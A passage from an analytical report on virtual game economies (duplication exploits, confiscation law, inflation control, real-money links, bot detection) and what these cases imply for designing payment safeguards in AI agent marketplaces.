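Hight wrote that Blizzard had considered a full rollback but decided against it because the servers would have been down for a long time and everybody would have lost their progress since the patch. Staff instead locked the accounts of the exploiters and of anyone holding gold or items for them, then banned some of these players and rolled back the accounts of others individually. By the time of the statement, they had recovered more than 85 percent of the excess gold. Players who had not taken part kept their gold, their items and any real money they had earned from sales. Blizzard donated the banned and suspended players' proceeds,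 and its own fees on their auctions, to a children's hospital charity.

This was probably the right choice, and the bug made it easier. Only very rich players could use it, so there were few accounts to examine, and the quick halt kept most of the false gold in or near those accounts. Blizzard could therefore leave the rest with the honest players who had received it. Players had feared much worse. While the auction houses were still closed, International Business Times quoted one who thought 20 million gold now bought only what 2 million had before, but that was a guess made before the recovery.

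### New World, late 2021

In Amazon's online game New World, players duplicated coin and resources by altering the messages their computers sent to the server. Amazon responded by disabling "all forms of wealth transfer between players", according to its announcement, quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns off all "wealth transfers" to stop gold duplication exploit*. The freeze covered direct trades, gifts of currency, guild treasuries and the trading post. It lasted a day, according to GameSpot's *New World Patch 1.0.5 Cracks Down On Gold Sellers*. The freeze severely disrupted the game because players' companies depended on taxes and most people earned money by selling to one another.

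The trade freeze also created a new bug that duplicated gold on territory projects, the shared works that improve a settlement, according to the patch notes from New World (2021). Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns wealth and character transfers back on* reports that Amazon said it would take back the extra gold even from player companies that had triggered the bug by accident. That seems fair, because those companies would lose only money that the operator's mistake had created.

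On November 2, Amazon banned the worst offenders, which removed over 80 percent of the duplicated value. It had to freeze trade again nearly two weeks after the first freeze, this time because of duplicated trophies. These rare items often sold for thousands of gold each, according to International Business Times' *'New World' Trading Disabled Again Due To Another Duplication Exploit*. Trade resumed on November 16, according to GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* (2021).

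According to Amazon's final statement, reproduced in full in *New World banned 1200 players for using the Dupe Exploit* (Vulkk, 2021), staff had banned 460 more players and removed 98 percent of the remaining copies by November 15. Combined with the earlier removals, this would leave about 0.4 percent of the original amount, ignoring any copies made in between. Amazon accepted that loss because the remainder belonged to players who had stumbled on the bug without taking advantage of it, and it did not ban those players.

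The total number of bans is unclear. The statement mentions "over 1200" and "460 additional", and Mein-MMO's *New World is now cracking down hard on gold dupes* adds the two to get more than 1,600, but the 1,200 may already include the 460. Although Amazon said that its logs tracked all these transactions, staff still needed about two weeks to work out where the copies had gone.

### The right to confiscate

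Operators use their terms of service to claim the power to seize property, and a court examined one such claim in a case about Linden Lab's Second Life. On April 30, 2006, Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, bought a parcel of virtual land for $300. Bragg sued after Linden Lab told him he had used an exploit, took the land back and froze his account, which contained all his other land, goods and currency.

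The company had advertised that residents owned what they made and bought. Its chief executive had told a magazine, "What you have in Second Life is real and it is yours." But the terms allowed Linden to close an account "for any reason or no reason" and to keep a customer's money on suspicion of fraud. A customer who objected had to go to arbitration in San Francisco. In *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc*, Judge Robreno (2007) estimated that this would cost $17,250, half of which Bragg would have to advance. He found the arbitration clause so one-sided that he refused to enforce it.

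The judge did not decide whether Linden could keep the property. The two sides settled confidentially in October 2007, and Linden restored Bragg's account. Koster observed in *Linden Lab settles Bragg lawsuit* that the industry had once again avoided the question of who owns virtual property.

A mock jury did answer a version of this question, voting 7–2 that Linden was justified in taking what Bragg had acquired through the exploit and 6–3 that it was not justified in taking the rest (Virtually Blind, *Mock Trial of "Bragg v. Linden"*). The vote has no legal force, but the distinction is sensible. Linden later accepted something close to it in a class action over accounts it had suspended or closed since April 2008. Under the revised settlement, according to modemworld.me (2013), Linden agreed to return up to 100 percent of members' currency balances, pay for their virtual land, and pay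 a flat $15 per account for virtual goods.

To be able to defend a seizure, an operator should confiscate only the proceeds of the exploit, temporarily freeze any other disputed property, and offer an appeal that costs less than the property is worth. Such an appeal is hard to offer in an agent marketplace, where a purchase may cost one cent and any human review costs more.

### Stablecoins and speed

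Settled stablecoin payments are irreversible, so a marketplace can roll back only its own records of credits, and this may create money. Suppose an agent has $100 in credits at 9:00 and withdraws them as stablecoins at 9:30. If the marketplace restores its 9:00 records, the agent has $100 in credits again and still has the stablecoins. A rollback must not reverse the records of completed withdrawals, and staff need to stop further withdrawals before starting it.

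Agents also leave little time for a decision, and Blizzard's half-hour response would be far too slow. In the example above, false coins took a day to reach 640 people. If every holder were an agent that passed on half its coins each second, about the time an x402 payment takes, the coins would reach 640 holders in six seconds.

A blockchain's operators can sometimes halt it. On December 27, 2025, an attacker counterfeited tokens on the Flow blockchain, which is not an agent marketplace, and extracted about $3.9 million. Flow (2026) reports that its validators, who confirm transactions, halted the network within six hours, and that the halt and freezes by exchanges contained most of the counterfeits. According to crypto.news, the developers first sought a full rollback but switched to a targeted recovery to preserve legitimate transactions. A month later, Flow (2026) announced the destruction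 of 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens. Flow faced much the same choice as Blizzard, except that it had no control over money that had left its network. A marketplace that uses someone else's blockchain could ask for a halt, but it is unlikely to get one over a loss of a few thousand dollars.

The marketplace needs substitutes, and the best ones probably act before the money leaves. One is to delay settlement, so that the marketplace records a sale immediately but holds the seller's money for a period during which it can cancel the payment. New World similarly barred accounts less than 72 hours old from trading or sending currency. The rule targeted coin sellers, but it would also slow down anyone who opened new accounts to move duplicated money. A similar rule for agents would delay new sellers' first payouts without affecting established sellers. The drawback is that honest newcomers would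 have to work for three days before being paid.

Spending caps limit a loss in advance. The Machine Payments Protocol, an open standard from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, already has a version in live use. An agent can lock a deposit in escrow and then sign small vouchers against it as it uses a service, so the deposit should be the most that a faulty session can cost. Mao and colleagues rated the protocol the most operationally mature of those they surveyed in early 2026. They found that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX had not yet released the escrow and dispute features of its competing protocol. Marketplaces also need a limit on total withdrawals, because an attacker with 1,000 agents, each capped at $10, can still take $10,000.

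A circuit breaker freezes activity automatically, for example by pausing withdrawals whenever an hour's total exceeds five times the usual amount. Only an automatic freeze is fast enough for agents, but it will sometimes stop honest trade, and an attacker may trigger it to shut the market down. New World's experience is a good reason to test what happens to half-finished payments when the breaker trips. A single marketplace can pause only what passes through its systems, so agents that pay each other directly would continue to trade.

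The issuer of a stablecoin may be able to freeze it after it has left the marketplace. Circle, for instance, can block an address from moving its coins. But the marketplace can only request a freeze. Before anyone at the issuer reads the request, a thief's agent can exchange the coins for a token that nobody can freeze. The coins may then belong to an honest seller of that token, who would bear the loss if the issuer froze them.

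Insurance pays the victim from a common fund but leaves the thief with the money. The fund would be small for now. A one percent levy on all the x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues counted would have raised $61,000 in 157 days, while the Flow attacker took about 64 times as much in one day. An insurer would also have to detect false claims, since one person can run both the agent that reports a theft and the agent that commits it.

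## Controlling the money supply and its link to real money

A virtual currency can lose value even without counterfeiting. If ordinary faucets create more money than sinks destroy, players have more to spend, and they bid up prices unless there are also more goods to buy.

### How a currency inflates

Next week's stock of currency equals this week's stock plus what faucets add, minus what sinks remove. Prices also depend on how many goods people trade and how fast they spend. Economists write this as MV = PY, where M is the stock of money, V is its velocity (how many times the average coin changes hands in a period), P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods sold. Both sides equal total spending. If velocity stays the same, prices rise whenever the stock of money grows faster than the quantity of goods sold.

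Suppose players in a small game have 1,000,000 coins and trade only healing potions. Monsters drop 100,000 coins a week and repair fees destroy 40,000, so the stock grows by 60,000 a week. Players spend each coin once a week on average. They trade 100,000 potions a week at first, and that number rises by 2,000 each week. The table compares the results with no tax and with a tax in which the operator takes 5 percent of every sale and destroys it.

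| Week | Coins, no tax | Potion price, no tax | Coins, 5% tax | Potion price, 5% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 1,000,000 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1,060,000 | 10.39 | 1,010,000 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 1,120,000 | 10.77 | 1,019,500 | 9.80 |
| 3 | 1,180,000 | 11.13 | 1,028,525 | 9.70 |
| 4 | 1,240,000 | 11.48 | 1,037,099 | 9.60 |
| 52 | 4,120,000 | 20.20 | 1,186,111 | 5.81 |

Without the tax, the money supply grows by 24 percent in four weeks and the supply of potions by only 8 percent, so the price rises by about 15 percent. With the tax, the money supply stops growing when weekly spending reaches 1,200,000 coins, because the tax then destroys 60,000 coins a week. Since players spend each coin once a week, the money supply settles at 1,200,000 coins. In general, it settles at weekly faucets minus other weekly sinks, divided by the product of the tax rate and weekly velocity.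 A 2 percent tax would let it reach 3,000,000 coins.

A percentage tax takes more when there is more money, so it steadies the money supply in a way that a fixed fee doesn't, but it doesn't keep prices steady. In the example, potions keep getting cheaper because players trade more of them every week while total spending levels off. To keep the price at 10, an operator would have to cut the tax or add more money through the faucets as production grew.

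Hoarding makes the result harder to interpret. If players spent each coin only once a fortnight, the tax would at first collect half as much, and the stock of coins would climb towards 2,400,000. Spending and prices would return to the same level, but players would have an extra 1,200,000 coins in savings, which they could spend all at once.

When a currency stops being useful, players pick another. In the early online game Asheron's Call, they priced goods in crystal shards, which everyone wanted for making weapons. Ludgate (2010), in *Virtual Economic Theory*, says they did this because coins were heavy and risky to carry. Marketplace's *Online gamers, don't skip Econ 101* (2006) instead describes hyperinflation in the game and blames operators who knew nothing about economics.

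### Ultima Online's closed economy

Ultima Online, a fantasy game that Origin Systems launched in 1997, tried to prevent inflation by reusing the resources that left its economy to create new goods. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) describes a central bank of basic resources. Making a sword took metal out of the bank, and when the sword broke, the metal went back. When the bank was empty, the game could not create new monsters or the loot they carried.

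The designers had not expected players to keep so much. One character had more than ten thousand identical shirts in his house. Tailors improved their skill by sewing, so they kept making shirts that nobody wanted, often with programs that repeated the mouse clicks. The cloth never returned to the bank, monsters stopped appearing, and players complained that the world had become boring. The designers added more resources, and players hoarded those as well. Taxes and upkeep fees on houses might have drained the hoards, but the designers thought players would never accept them. They eventually stopped recycling resources that left the game and had the faucets create new ones at a roughly constant rate.

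The shopkeepers failed for a similar reason. They were programs that had to stay solvent, and they soon had piles of shirts and no cash. When they stopped buying, many players reported it as a bug. The designers gave in and let shopkeepers create gold to pay for unwanted goods, up to about ten items an hour.

A duplication bug makes this evidence harder to interpret. Players cloned gold for months, prices rose by a factor of hundreds of thousands to millions, depending on the estimate, and many players went back to barter. One designer said the counterfeiting had ruined the experiment. But fake gold doesn't explain why the monsters ran out, so the hoarding explanation is probably right.

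The open system did better for a while. In *The evolution of UO's economy*, Koster recalls that a dollar bought 200 gold from about three months after launch until well after he left the project. He partly credits thieves, who were so rich that they let much of what they stole decay. The Renaissance expansion then protected players from thieves and made it easier to earn gold from monsters. When Koster last checked, gold was worth a hundredth of its old value. Since both changes came together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the fall.

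Koster also explains why an operator can't just let its currency slide. The designers had written fixed amounts of gold into the whole game, from monsters' rewards to the price of a castle. Raising the rewards to keep up with prices would have created still more gold. Too little money in circulation and too much have both driven players away, according to Koster, in *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?*

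Most of the sinks that Origin added later were disappointing. It sold blue armour through shopkeepers, and the players who made armour were furious that they couldn't make blue armour themselves. An auction of red hair dye raised a lot of gold, but staff had to put up barriers and post guards to stop fights in the queue.

Changing how vendor rent was calculated worked much better. Players could hire automated vendors, and the rent at first depended on what the goods were made of. Players used the vendors as safes by setting prices no one would pay. Origin then based the rent on the asking price, which made this expensive, and the practice dropped sharply.

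### EVE Online's published accounts

CCP Games, the Icelandic company behind the space game EVE Online, hired an economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, in 2007. He stayed until 2014, according to PC Gamer. His quarterly newsletters covered subscriptions, popular ships and market prices until CCP cancelled them, as Engadget reported. In *CCP releases EVE Quarterly Economic Newsletter*, Reahard (2011) quotes him on how much the economy depended on war, which makes sense because players have to replace the ships they lose. CCP now publishes monthly reports with the raw data attached. In 2025 it hired another economist, Stefán Þórarinsson, formerly of Iceland's central bank, for a newer game, EVE Frontier.

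Watching the money supply alone can be misleading, as EVE Online's recent figures show. The supply of the game's currency, ISK, grew 7.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2.5 quadrillion, according to a player's blog post, *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (Nosy Gamer, 2026). Mineral prices kept falling that quarter. In February 2026, mineral prices were about 52 percent lower than a year earlier, ship prices 21 percent lower and ship module prices 13 percent lower, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026).

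This is consistent with the equation, because the other terms were also changing. Production had been rising for about 18 months by September 2025, according to EVE Online's report for that month, and mining increased again after an expansion. Velocity was falling. Players spent 777.3 trillion ISK in February 2026, including purchases of subscription tokens, so the average ISK changed hands roughly once every three months. In March, faucets rose by 17 percent and every price index in EVE Online's report fell again. In April, according to the next report, faucets fell back and mineral prices rose by 9 percent, while players fought two large battles and mined less.

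Part of the drop in velocity may come from how CCP counts the money supply. It removes an account's ISK only after 90 days without activity (Nosy Gamer, 2026, *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026*). Until then, the ISK of a player who has quit still counts, though nobody is spending it. Over 2025, players leaving and returning, together with corrections by staff, reduced the money supply by 12.3 percent of its starting amount. Departures aren't a true sink, because players who return bring their ISK back. An operator running the conservation check described earlier therefore needs a separate line for dormant balances.

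Even CCP has trouble measuring the total money supply. In EVE Online's October 2025 report, CCP admitted that two of its charts disagreed because they used different data. The next month's chart showed that the supply had fallen 4 percent to 2,379.4 trillion ISK. Nosy Gamer (2025) thought this was odd just after a popular expansion, checked the data file and found that the supply had risen 5.5 percent to 2,614.5 trillion. An operator who trusted the chart might have increased the flow of new money when there was already plenty. Comparing monthly totals can also mislead. Spending fell 7.6 percent from January to February 2026, but February was three days shorter, and spending per day rose 2.3 percent.

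Minerals lost half their value in a year, so it's hard to argue that the economists or the reports have kept prices stable. The clearer benefit is that outsiders can find mistakes.

Ludgate instead attributed what he regarded as EVE's stability to players rarely earning money there while pursuing something else. He contrasted this with a set of daily quests in World of Warcraft, which players did to gain access to a new area and which also gave them a lot of gold they hadn't been looking for. Before adding a reward, it is useful to check whether it will give people money they aren't seeking. But Ludgate went too far in calling EVE a game without money coming in and going out. EVE pays bounties, and money earned on purpose adds just as much to the supply as money earned incidentally.

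### Old School RuneScape's tax

Old School RuneScape, which Jagex launched in 2013 from a 2007 version of its game, is the closest real case to the worked example. After consulting economists, Jagex proposed in November 2021 to take 2 percent of every sale on the Grand Exchange, the auction house where most trade takes place. It started in December with a 1 percent tax. MMO Fallout's *OSRS Begins Taxing Grand Exchange* (2021) reports a maximum tax of 5 million coins per item and no tax on items under 100 coins.

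Jagex doubled the rate to 2 percent in May 2025. According to GamesRadar+'s *Defying the British dev behind their MMO's "casual doubling of our taxes"*, it did so without the player vote it holds on many changes. The cap stayed at 5 million coins, so the increase did not affect the most expensive goods. The seller of an item worth a billion coins still pays half a percent.

Jagex puts part of this money into a fund for buying goods instead of destroying it. When a player offers an item from a chosen list, the system buys and deletes it if the fund has enough money and the day's limit for that item hasn't been reached. Jagex does this because boss monsters can drop more copies of a weapon than there are players to use it, and the game has few other ways to remove them.

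Deleting the coins collected through the tax lowers prices, while spending them on items raises prices, because the coins return to players and the items leave the game. Buying items is a sensible way to protect the value of boss loot, but Jagex can't also count the coins it spends this way as inflation control.

The best measurement comes from a bachelor's thesis. Pahta (2025), in *Virtual Economies and Macroeconomic Dynamics*, built a price index from 20 items, such as food, potions, armour and logs:

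| Year | Change in prices |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | +19.1% |
| 2022 | −16.1% |
| 2023 | +9.5% |
| 2024 | −1.9% |
| 2025, to August | −5.8% |

Compounded, these changes leave prices about 1 percent higher than at the end of 2020, which looks like excellent control. Pahta thinks the tax was the most likely cause of the 2022 fall. The timing fits, but prices rose by 9.5 percent the next year with the same tax in place. The 2021 rise also came during the pandemic, when more people were playing and more were farming gold to sell, so some of it might have reversed without the tax.

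The choice of items is a bigger problem. Pahta needed goods with prices going back to 2015, but better equipment has since replaced many of them, and bots produce others in bulk. Pahta acknowledges that players and Jagex generally believe prices have been rising, and the price of bonds supports that belief. A bond is a token that Jagex sells for real money and that gives 14 days of membership. Its price in coins rose by 900 percent between 2015 and 2025, while its dollar price rose from $5.99 to $8.99, so a dollar spent on bonds bought between six and seven times as many coins in 2025 as in 2015. The tax probably slowed inflation, but this evidence can't show by how much.

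The main RuneScape game has a similar tax for a different reason. Jagex was changing what players pay when they die, which had been a large sink, and announced a 2 percent sales levy to compensate. In *Death And Taxes*, the player Mel 624 estimated that death costs had been removing 69.8 billion coins a day and that Jagex was cutting them by 80 percent. If that is right, the levy would need about 2.8 trillion coins of taxable sales a day to replace what was lost. Any operator can do the same calculation before replacing one sink with another.

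### Connecting a game to real money

The operator also has to decide how permeable the economy should be. Games have tried most of the possibilities:

| Arrangement | Example | Official way to buy in | Official way to cash out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | EverQuest in 2001 | No | No |
| Subscription token | EVE Online, World of Warcraft | Yes | No |
| Operator's exchange | Second Life | Yes | Yes |
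| Open token | Axie Infinity | Yes | Yes, on outside markets |

Bans on real-money trading don't fully stop it, as Sony found with EverQuest. Jagex forbids all such trading in Old School RuneScape apart from its own bonds, and PC Gamer reports that it now threatens buyers as well as sellers with permanent bans. One operation selling RuneScape gold nevertheless took in €415,484 between 2021 and 2023, a figure that became public through a VAT dispute, according to GamesRadar+.

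A ban on selling game currency for real money can work better if the operator also restricts trade inside the game, but that is hard on honest players. Jagex, which runs RuneScape, blocked trades of very unequal value for about three years. This hindered gold sellers because their buyers pay outside the game, so the seller hands over coins and gets nothing in return inside it. Jagex restored free trade in February 2011, and the price of swordfish then fell from nearly 500 coins to under 200, according to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Economy*. One likely reason is that people who ran bots could sell their output again.

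A subscription token gives players one official way to bring real money into a game. In World of Warcraft, one player buys a WoW Token from Blizzard, for $20 when it launched in the US in 2015, and sells it for gold to another player, who uses it for a month of playing time. Blizzard receives the dollars, and the sale creates no new gold because the gold only moves between players. Blizzard's software sets the gold price according to supply and demand, and whoever buys a token with gold can't resell it. EVE's token, PLEX, is more open to speculation because players can trade it repeatedly. CCP set up a single market for PLEX across the whole game in July 2025, and by the end of the year its price in ISK had fallen by 20 percent.

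Tokens give honest buyers a safe alternative to the black market, and the operator can use them to see what its currency is worth. But they don't help people who want to exchange gold for dollars. The gold sellers in the VAT case were in business years after Jagex began selling bonds.

Second Life residents can trade Linden dollars for US dollars on the LindeX, an exchange run by Linden Lab. The rate has stayed near 250 Linden dollars to one US dollar for many years, partly because Linden Lab creates and sells new Linden dollars when demand is high. This managed exchange rate, similar to those of some small countries, has worked well. Letting residents cash out also brought Linden Lab under financial regulation. It set up a licensed subsidiary, Tilia, to handle payouts, and residents have to prove their identity before they can withdraw money. Such identity checks would be awkward in a marketplace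 where anyone can create an agent in a second.

Axie Infinity, a game from the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis, went furthest in linking play to real money. Players battled with cartoon pets called Axies and earned a token, Smooth Love Potion, which they could sell on cryptocurrency exchanges. At the game's peak, the three Axies a player needed to start often cost several hundred dollars. Many players in the Philippines treated the game as a job.

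The main sink was breeding, in which players spent tokens to create new Axies, mainly to sell to newcomers. The number of tokens issued therefore grew with the number of people playing, while the number spent on breeding depended on how many people were joining. When growth slowed, breeders needed fewer tokens, but existing players kept earning and selling them.

The token peaked at more than 35 cents in July 2021 and was worth less than one cent by mid-2022. Sky Mavis cut the rewards sharply in February 2022, but this was too late. The token had already lost most of its value when hackers stole more than $600 million from the game's blockchain bridge in March and the whole cryptocurrency market fell that spring. Ultima Online's gold fell by a comparable amount, but most players there could still enjoy the game, while Axie's players lost wages and savings.

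Openness can also cause trouble in an economy without inflation. Valve, which makes Counter-Strike, sold $2.49 keys that opened boxes of decorated weapons. The keys worked very well as money because they were identical, players could trade them freely, and Valve would always sell more at the same price. In October 2019 Valve announced that fraud networks had started using keys to launder their gains, and that it believed nearly all the keys then being traded or resold came from fraud. It made new keys usable only by the account that bought them. Honest traders lost a convenient currency, but people could still buy keys to open boxes. The weapons remained tradable, so launderers could have switched to those, though their prices vary and they are harder to sell in bulk.

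### Where agent markets can inflate

An x402 marketplace that settles in stablecoins has no faucet. The issuer creates coins in exchange for dollars, and the marketplace operator can't create any. The price of a freight table may fall because computing gets cheaper or rise because a seller has no competition, but agents can't cause general inflation by completing too many tasks. Most of what game operators have learned about faucets therefore doesn't apply to these markets.

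Virtual worlds' money sinks don't carry over to agent marketplaces either. Jagex can delete the coins it collects when it taxes a sale. A marketplace that takes 2 percent of a stablecoin payment spends that money on staff and servers, so the fee doesn't change the money supply.

The problem comes back when an operator gives away credit that costs nothing to create. If a marketplace gives each new agent $5 of free credit, a person who registers 10,000 agents gets $50,000 of credit. If the marketplace has promised to pay sellers a dollar for every dollar of credit, prices stay the same and the marketplace loses up to $50,000. If it has made no such promise, sellers will start to charge more credits for the same work, which is ordinary inflation. If the credits are tokens traded on an exchange, their price falls and everyone holding them loses money.

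The marketplace could borrow some precautions from games. It could give the credit only after an agent's first paid purchase, so that fake agents cost money. It could also make credits expire and, as Valve did with keys, tie them to the account that received them. Even with both limits, a person with 10,000 agents could spend the credit on their own services and collect the dollars as the seller, so the marketplace should not turn free credit into cash for sellers it hasn't checked.

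Rewards for trading volume are worse than sign-up credit, because an agent can keep trading with itself to collect them. A marketplace that paid its own token for each transaction would have the same faucet as Axie, but without needing real players, and its token would probably fail faster. Reputation points can inflate too. If every completed job adds points and nothing removes them, an agent's total mostly reflects how long it has been in the marketplace. Making points expire would be a reasonable sink.

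Tomašev and colleagues see a separate currency as a way to keep a crash among agents from spreading, with some human oversight of the exchange into ordinary money. They also expect that agents in high-risk sectors may first need testing in a sealed economy, which is a good idea and doesn't require a permanent currency. A serious drawback of a permanent currency is that somebody would have to issue it and manage its supply. Experienced game operators find this difficult, and a market in dollars avoids it.

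Agents would make that job harder because they can quickly change how fast they spend. In the potion example, if players suddenly spent each coin ten times a week, the price would rise tenfold. The 5 percent tax would then remove coins until only 120,000 remained. Human players are unlikely to speed up that much in an afternoon, but agents could after a software update.

A closed currency is also less useful to sellers. Players accept PLEX because they want playing time, but a company that sells information on freight prices has to pay its staff in ordinary money. Computing time might be a partial exception, since nearly every agent needs it. Tomašev and colleagues mention exchanging an agent currency for a computing budget, and a credit that always bought a fixed amount of computing would be worth at least as much as that computing. Sellers with other bills would still want dollars, and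 if the operator refused to convert their credits, they would probably find someone else to do it.

For now the open arrangement seems better. Trade through x402 is only about $39,000 a day, so its collapse would barely affect the ordinary economy, and spending caps and delayed withdrawals can slow a loss without a new currency. The case for separation would be stronger if agents began to hold large balances or lend to one another, because one agent's failure could then bankrupt the principals of many others.

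## Policing bots when every participant is automated

A currency that people can exchange for dollars attracts gold farmers, who collect it for a living. Most of the work is repetitive, such as killing the same monsters for hours, so farmers often leave it to bots, programs that play in place of a person. Accounts are cheap or free. Many players would rather pay than put in the hours. The designers of Lineage, a fantasy game popular in South Korea, expected its best players to need three and a half years at three hours a day to reach the top rank, according to *You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016), a study of three games.

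On one server of the online game Aion, the average gold-farming group had 83 characters and held currency worth about $42,000, or roughly $500 per character. Individuals farm too, and during Venezuela's economic crisis some people sold RuneScape gold because it paid better than a salaried job.

### When a bot makes money

A bot is profitable if its daily income minus its daily running cost, multiplied by the number of days it is expected to run before a ban, exceeds the cost of its account. Suppose a bot earns $1.00 a day, costs $0.20 a day to run, lasts 30 days and uses an account that cost $6. The table shows the effect of an operator making one of these invented numbers 50 percent worse for the bot's owner.

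| Change | Income | Total cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $30 | $12 | $18 |
| Income falls to $0.50 a day | $15 | $12 | $3 |
| The ban comes after 15 days | $15 | $9 | $6 |
| The account costs $9 | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Running the bot costs $0.30 a day | $30 | $15 | $15 |

Cutting income does the most damage to any profitable bot, because its income is larger than all its costs combined. An earlier ban does slightly less damage, since the owner also saves on running costs.

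Equal percentage changes aren't equally easy to make, though. This bot would make no profit if bans came after seven and a half days, but that would take a much better detector. Raising the account price to $24 would have the same effect and be easier, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

If accounts are free, a bot makes money from its first day, and its owner can replace it after every ban. Bans alone can't make it unprofitable unless they come before it has transferred its earnings.

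Lee and colleagues did a similar calculation for Lineage, where a monthly subscription cost $25, or about 6 million units of gold. They assumed that a bot could collect 50,000 units an hour, slightly more than any bot in their data, so it had to play 120 hours a month to cover the fee. But they also found a large group of bots playing less than 10 hours a week on a new server, where gold sold for at least ten times the usual price. At that price, a bot could cover the fee in 12 hours a month or less.

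### How operators catch bots

The method in the 2016 study measures how repetitive a character's activity is. It divides a week of activity into five-minute slots and counts each kind of event, such as kills, trades and pickups, in each slot. It converts each slot's counts into one number, the cosine similarity between the list of counts and a list of ones. That number is 1 if every kind of event is equally common and lower if a few kinds dominate. The character's self-similarity is 1 minus half the standard deviation of these numbers.

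With three kinds of event, a bot that logs 10 kills, 10 pickups and no chat in every slot scores 0.82 each time, so its self-similarity is exactly 1. A person who matches the bot in one slot, only chats in the next and logs three of each event in another scores 0.82, 0.58 and 1, for a self-similarity of 0.91. However, a slot with only kills and a slot with only chat both score 0.58, so a person who switched between the two would look perfectly repetitive. The team added 13 other measures, including playing time and the number of trades.

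Staff made themselves invisible and watched characters to find out which were bots. In the three games, the full model had a 0.94 to 0.99 chance of ranking a random bot as more likely to be a bot than a random person. With self-similarity alone, the chance was 0.83 to 0.96.

These are good results, but the paper doesn't report how many innocent players the system flagged, so they don't give an error rate for bans. Even a small error rate matters when most players are honest. Suppose 5 percent of 200,000 players are bots, and a detector catches 95 percent of the bots but also flags 1 percent of the people. It flags 9,500 bots and 1,900 people, so if every flagged player is banned, one ban in six is a mistake. The test was also easier than real policing because the team kept only the characters that all the watchers agreed on. In live use, which led to more than 15,000 bans, the team reduced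 mistakes by also checking payment history and whether other bots had used the same internet address.

An operator can tune a bot detector to flag fewer honest players or to miss fewer bots. *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, a study of Ragnarok Online, detected bots from the timing of the commands that players' computers sent. Its cautious setting flagged no honest players in the data, while a more aggressive setting caught more bots.

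Trading records provide different evidence, because farmers have to move their gold to whoever sells it. Lee and colleagues found that banned characters played longer than others but owned less, and that many passed their goods to one collector, forming a star shape on a chart of trades.

*Dark Gold*, by Keegan and colleagues (2010), examined how well farmers' trading networks survive when an operator removes accounts. Boing Boing's *Similarities between gold farming networks and drug dealing networks* (2010) reports that removing the best-connected 5 percent of farmers left less than half the network connected. The wider network, which included the players who traded with farmers, was about ten times less sensitive to removals. So it makes sense to ban the best-connected farmers first, but farmers can hide much of their business among ordinary trade. The calculation also doesn't account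 for farmers opening new accounts.

Operators often delay bans and carry them out in waves. An immediate ban shows a bot's maker which change in behaviour led to it, and the maker can keep adjusting the program until it avoids a ban. RuneScape's developers had this problem in 2011, when they spent days on each change and bot makers got around it within hours, according to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012). Waiting hides which behaviour led to the ban and catches more accounts at once, but bots keep earning in the meantime, which counts as a longer life under the break-even rule.

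Players can also report bots, but their accuracy varies widely. In EVE Online's ban report for October 2026, one of the ten most active reporters had sent 1,103 reports and found 13 bots, a success rate of 1.2 percent, while another was right 99 percent of the time. In *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online During the Seasonal News*, the source of these figures, wilhelm2451 (2026) notes that so much in EVE runs by itself that a bot is hard to tell from a player who has left the keyboard. Players had reported fewer than half of those CCP banned for botting that month. CCP also removed 3.2 trillion ISK from players involved in illicit real-money sales, about 0.1 percent of the money supply at the end of 2025.

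CCP Games' *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) lists 3,165 accounts banned for using automated software in June 2026. The number of actual bots was smaller, because CCP bans all of a player's accounts when one of them breaks this rule. CCP reviews every case itself. According to CCP Games' *EVE Security Update* (2020), about a quarter of 107,000 player reports had led to permanent bans, so banning on reports alone would have been a serious mistake.

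### RuneScape's trade limits

The best evidence on what reduces botting comes from RuneScape, because Jagex imposed a strict rule on everybody and later removed it. By 2007 gold sellers threatened the company. Many paid for their accounts with stolen credit cards, and co-founder Andrew Gower wrote in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that card fines could have bankrupted the company.

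In December 2007 Jagex announced that no player would be able to gain or lose more than 3,000 coins in unbalanced trades every 15 minutes. Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* explains that the limit applied immediately to certain accounts, most of them new, because banned sellers kept opening new accounts. Other players would only get warnings until January. When the full limit arrived, Jagex raised it to as much as 30,000 coins for paying members who had completed many of the game's quests, according to its *Unbalanced Trade Removal*.

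The design was clever because it restricted the buyer too. Someone with a 3,000-coin limit who bought 10 million coins would have waited nearly 35 days for delivery, and the seller could not shorten the wait by using more accounts. Jagex also blocked other ways to deliver gold. It hid valuable items that players dropped on the ground, and it removed fights for loot in an area called the Wilderness, where a seller could have delivered gold by losing on purpose.

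Honest players could no longer give a friend an expensive present, bet large sums on duels or win a fortune in the Wilderness. On the Grand Exchange they had to trade within 5 percent of the market price. Some padded their trades with junk items to make the official values match, and Jagex tolerated this. In *A Word About Our Updates*, Jagex accepted that the change would be tough on law-abiding players and said the company would certainly not gain money or members from it.

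A year later Gower wrote that botting, gold selling and card fraud were all "at some of the lowest levels I have ever seen." He said he would make the same decision again, although he regretted not having new combat worlds ready first.

The effect on subscriptions is less clear. The trade magazine MCV reports that paying subscribers rose from 850,000 in 2006 to more than a million in 2007. According to an unsourced estimate on RuneScape Wiki, players cancelled more than 60,000 memberships after the December changes, which would be about 6 percent. But GamesIndustry.biz's *MMO Week* reported in 2008 that RuneScape was helping Jagex grow by around 35 percent a year. Some of that growth came before the limits, so it doesn't show that they were harmless, but subscriptions evidently didn't collapse.

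At the end of 2010, Jagex let players decide whether to bring back free trade and the Wilderness. WorthPlaying reports more than 1.2 million votes, over 91 percent of them in favour, though anyone with several accounts could presumably vote more than once. Jagex restored both on February 1, 2011.

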